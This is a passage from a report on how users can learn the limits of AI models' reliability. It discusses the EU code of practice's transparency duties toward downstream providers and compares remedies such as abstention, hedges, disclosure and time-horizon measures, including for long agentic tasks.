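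The duty to give a good understanding of limitations could be much stronger than that list, depending on how much detail regulators expect. A statement that the model may make mistakes would be of little use to a developer, but error rates for narrow kinds of task, with the settings used to measure them, could change what the developer builds.

The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, concerns documentation for downstream providers and for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the rules. The documentation is not intended for ordinary users. A draft from March encouraged companies to consider making it public, in whole or in part (European Commission (2025)), but did not require them to do so.

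Users may still benefit indirectly. A business that learns a model is bad at answering questions about drug interactions could block them, add a warning or have a pharmacist review the answers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the information as a way for downstream providers to understand the model, so whether users benefit depends largely on what those businesses do with it. When one company makes both the model and the chatbot, documentation shared with downstream developers doesn't help that chatbot's users.

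Public documentation would help researchers and journalists more than most users, who are unlikely to read a technical file before asking a question. A short notice in the product when a request falls into a category with a known high error rate might be more useful. The company would have to measure error rates by category and the software would have to recognise which requests belong to each one, which brings back the problem of predicting success on a new request.

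### Before the request or after the answer

| Remedy | When it informs the user | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand ratings | Before the model answers, if a product shows the prediction | Less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question |
| Time horizons | Before the request | Apply to a field as a whole, and can't establish very high reliability |
| Training with feedback | Before the request | Covers only practised tasks and goes out of date |
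| Disclosure | Before the request, if it reaches the user | EU duties are aimed at developers and regulators |
| Abstention | In place of an answer | Withholds some right answers |
| Hedges and uncertainty displays | With the answer | Can reduce checking or lead people to reject right answers |
| Sources and prompts to check | With or after the answer | Need time and often expertise |

For a quick question, it often makes little difference whether the warning comes before or after the answer, because the user has lost only a few seconds and can still ignore the answer. The timing matters much more when a model works for hours or acts on someone's behalf, because by the time it finishes it may have spent money, sent a message or deleted a file. But the tools that could warn people before such work starts are less developed than those that warn them afterward. METR can't yet measure high reliability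 on long tasks, and the models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their own chances of success.
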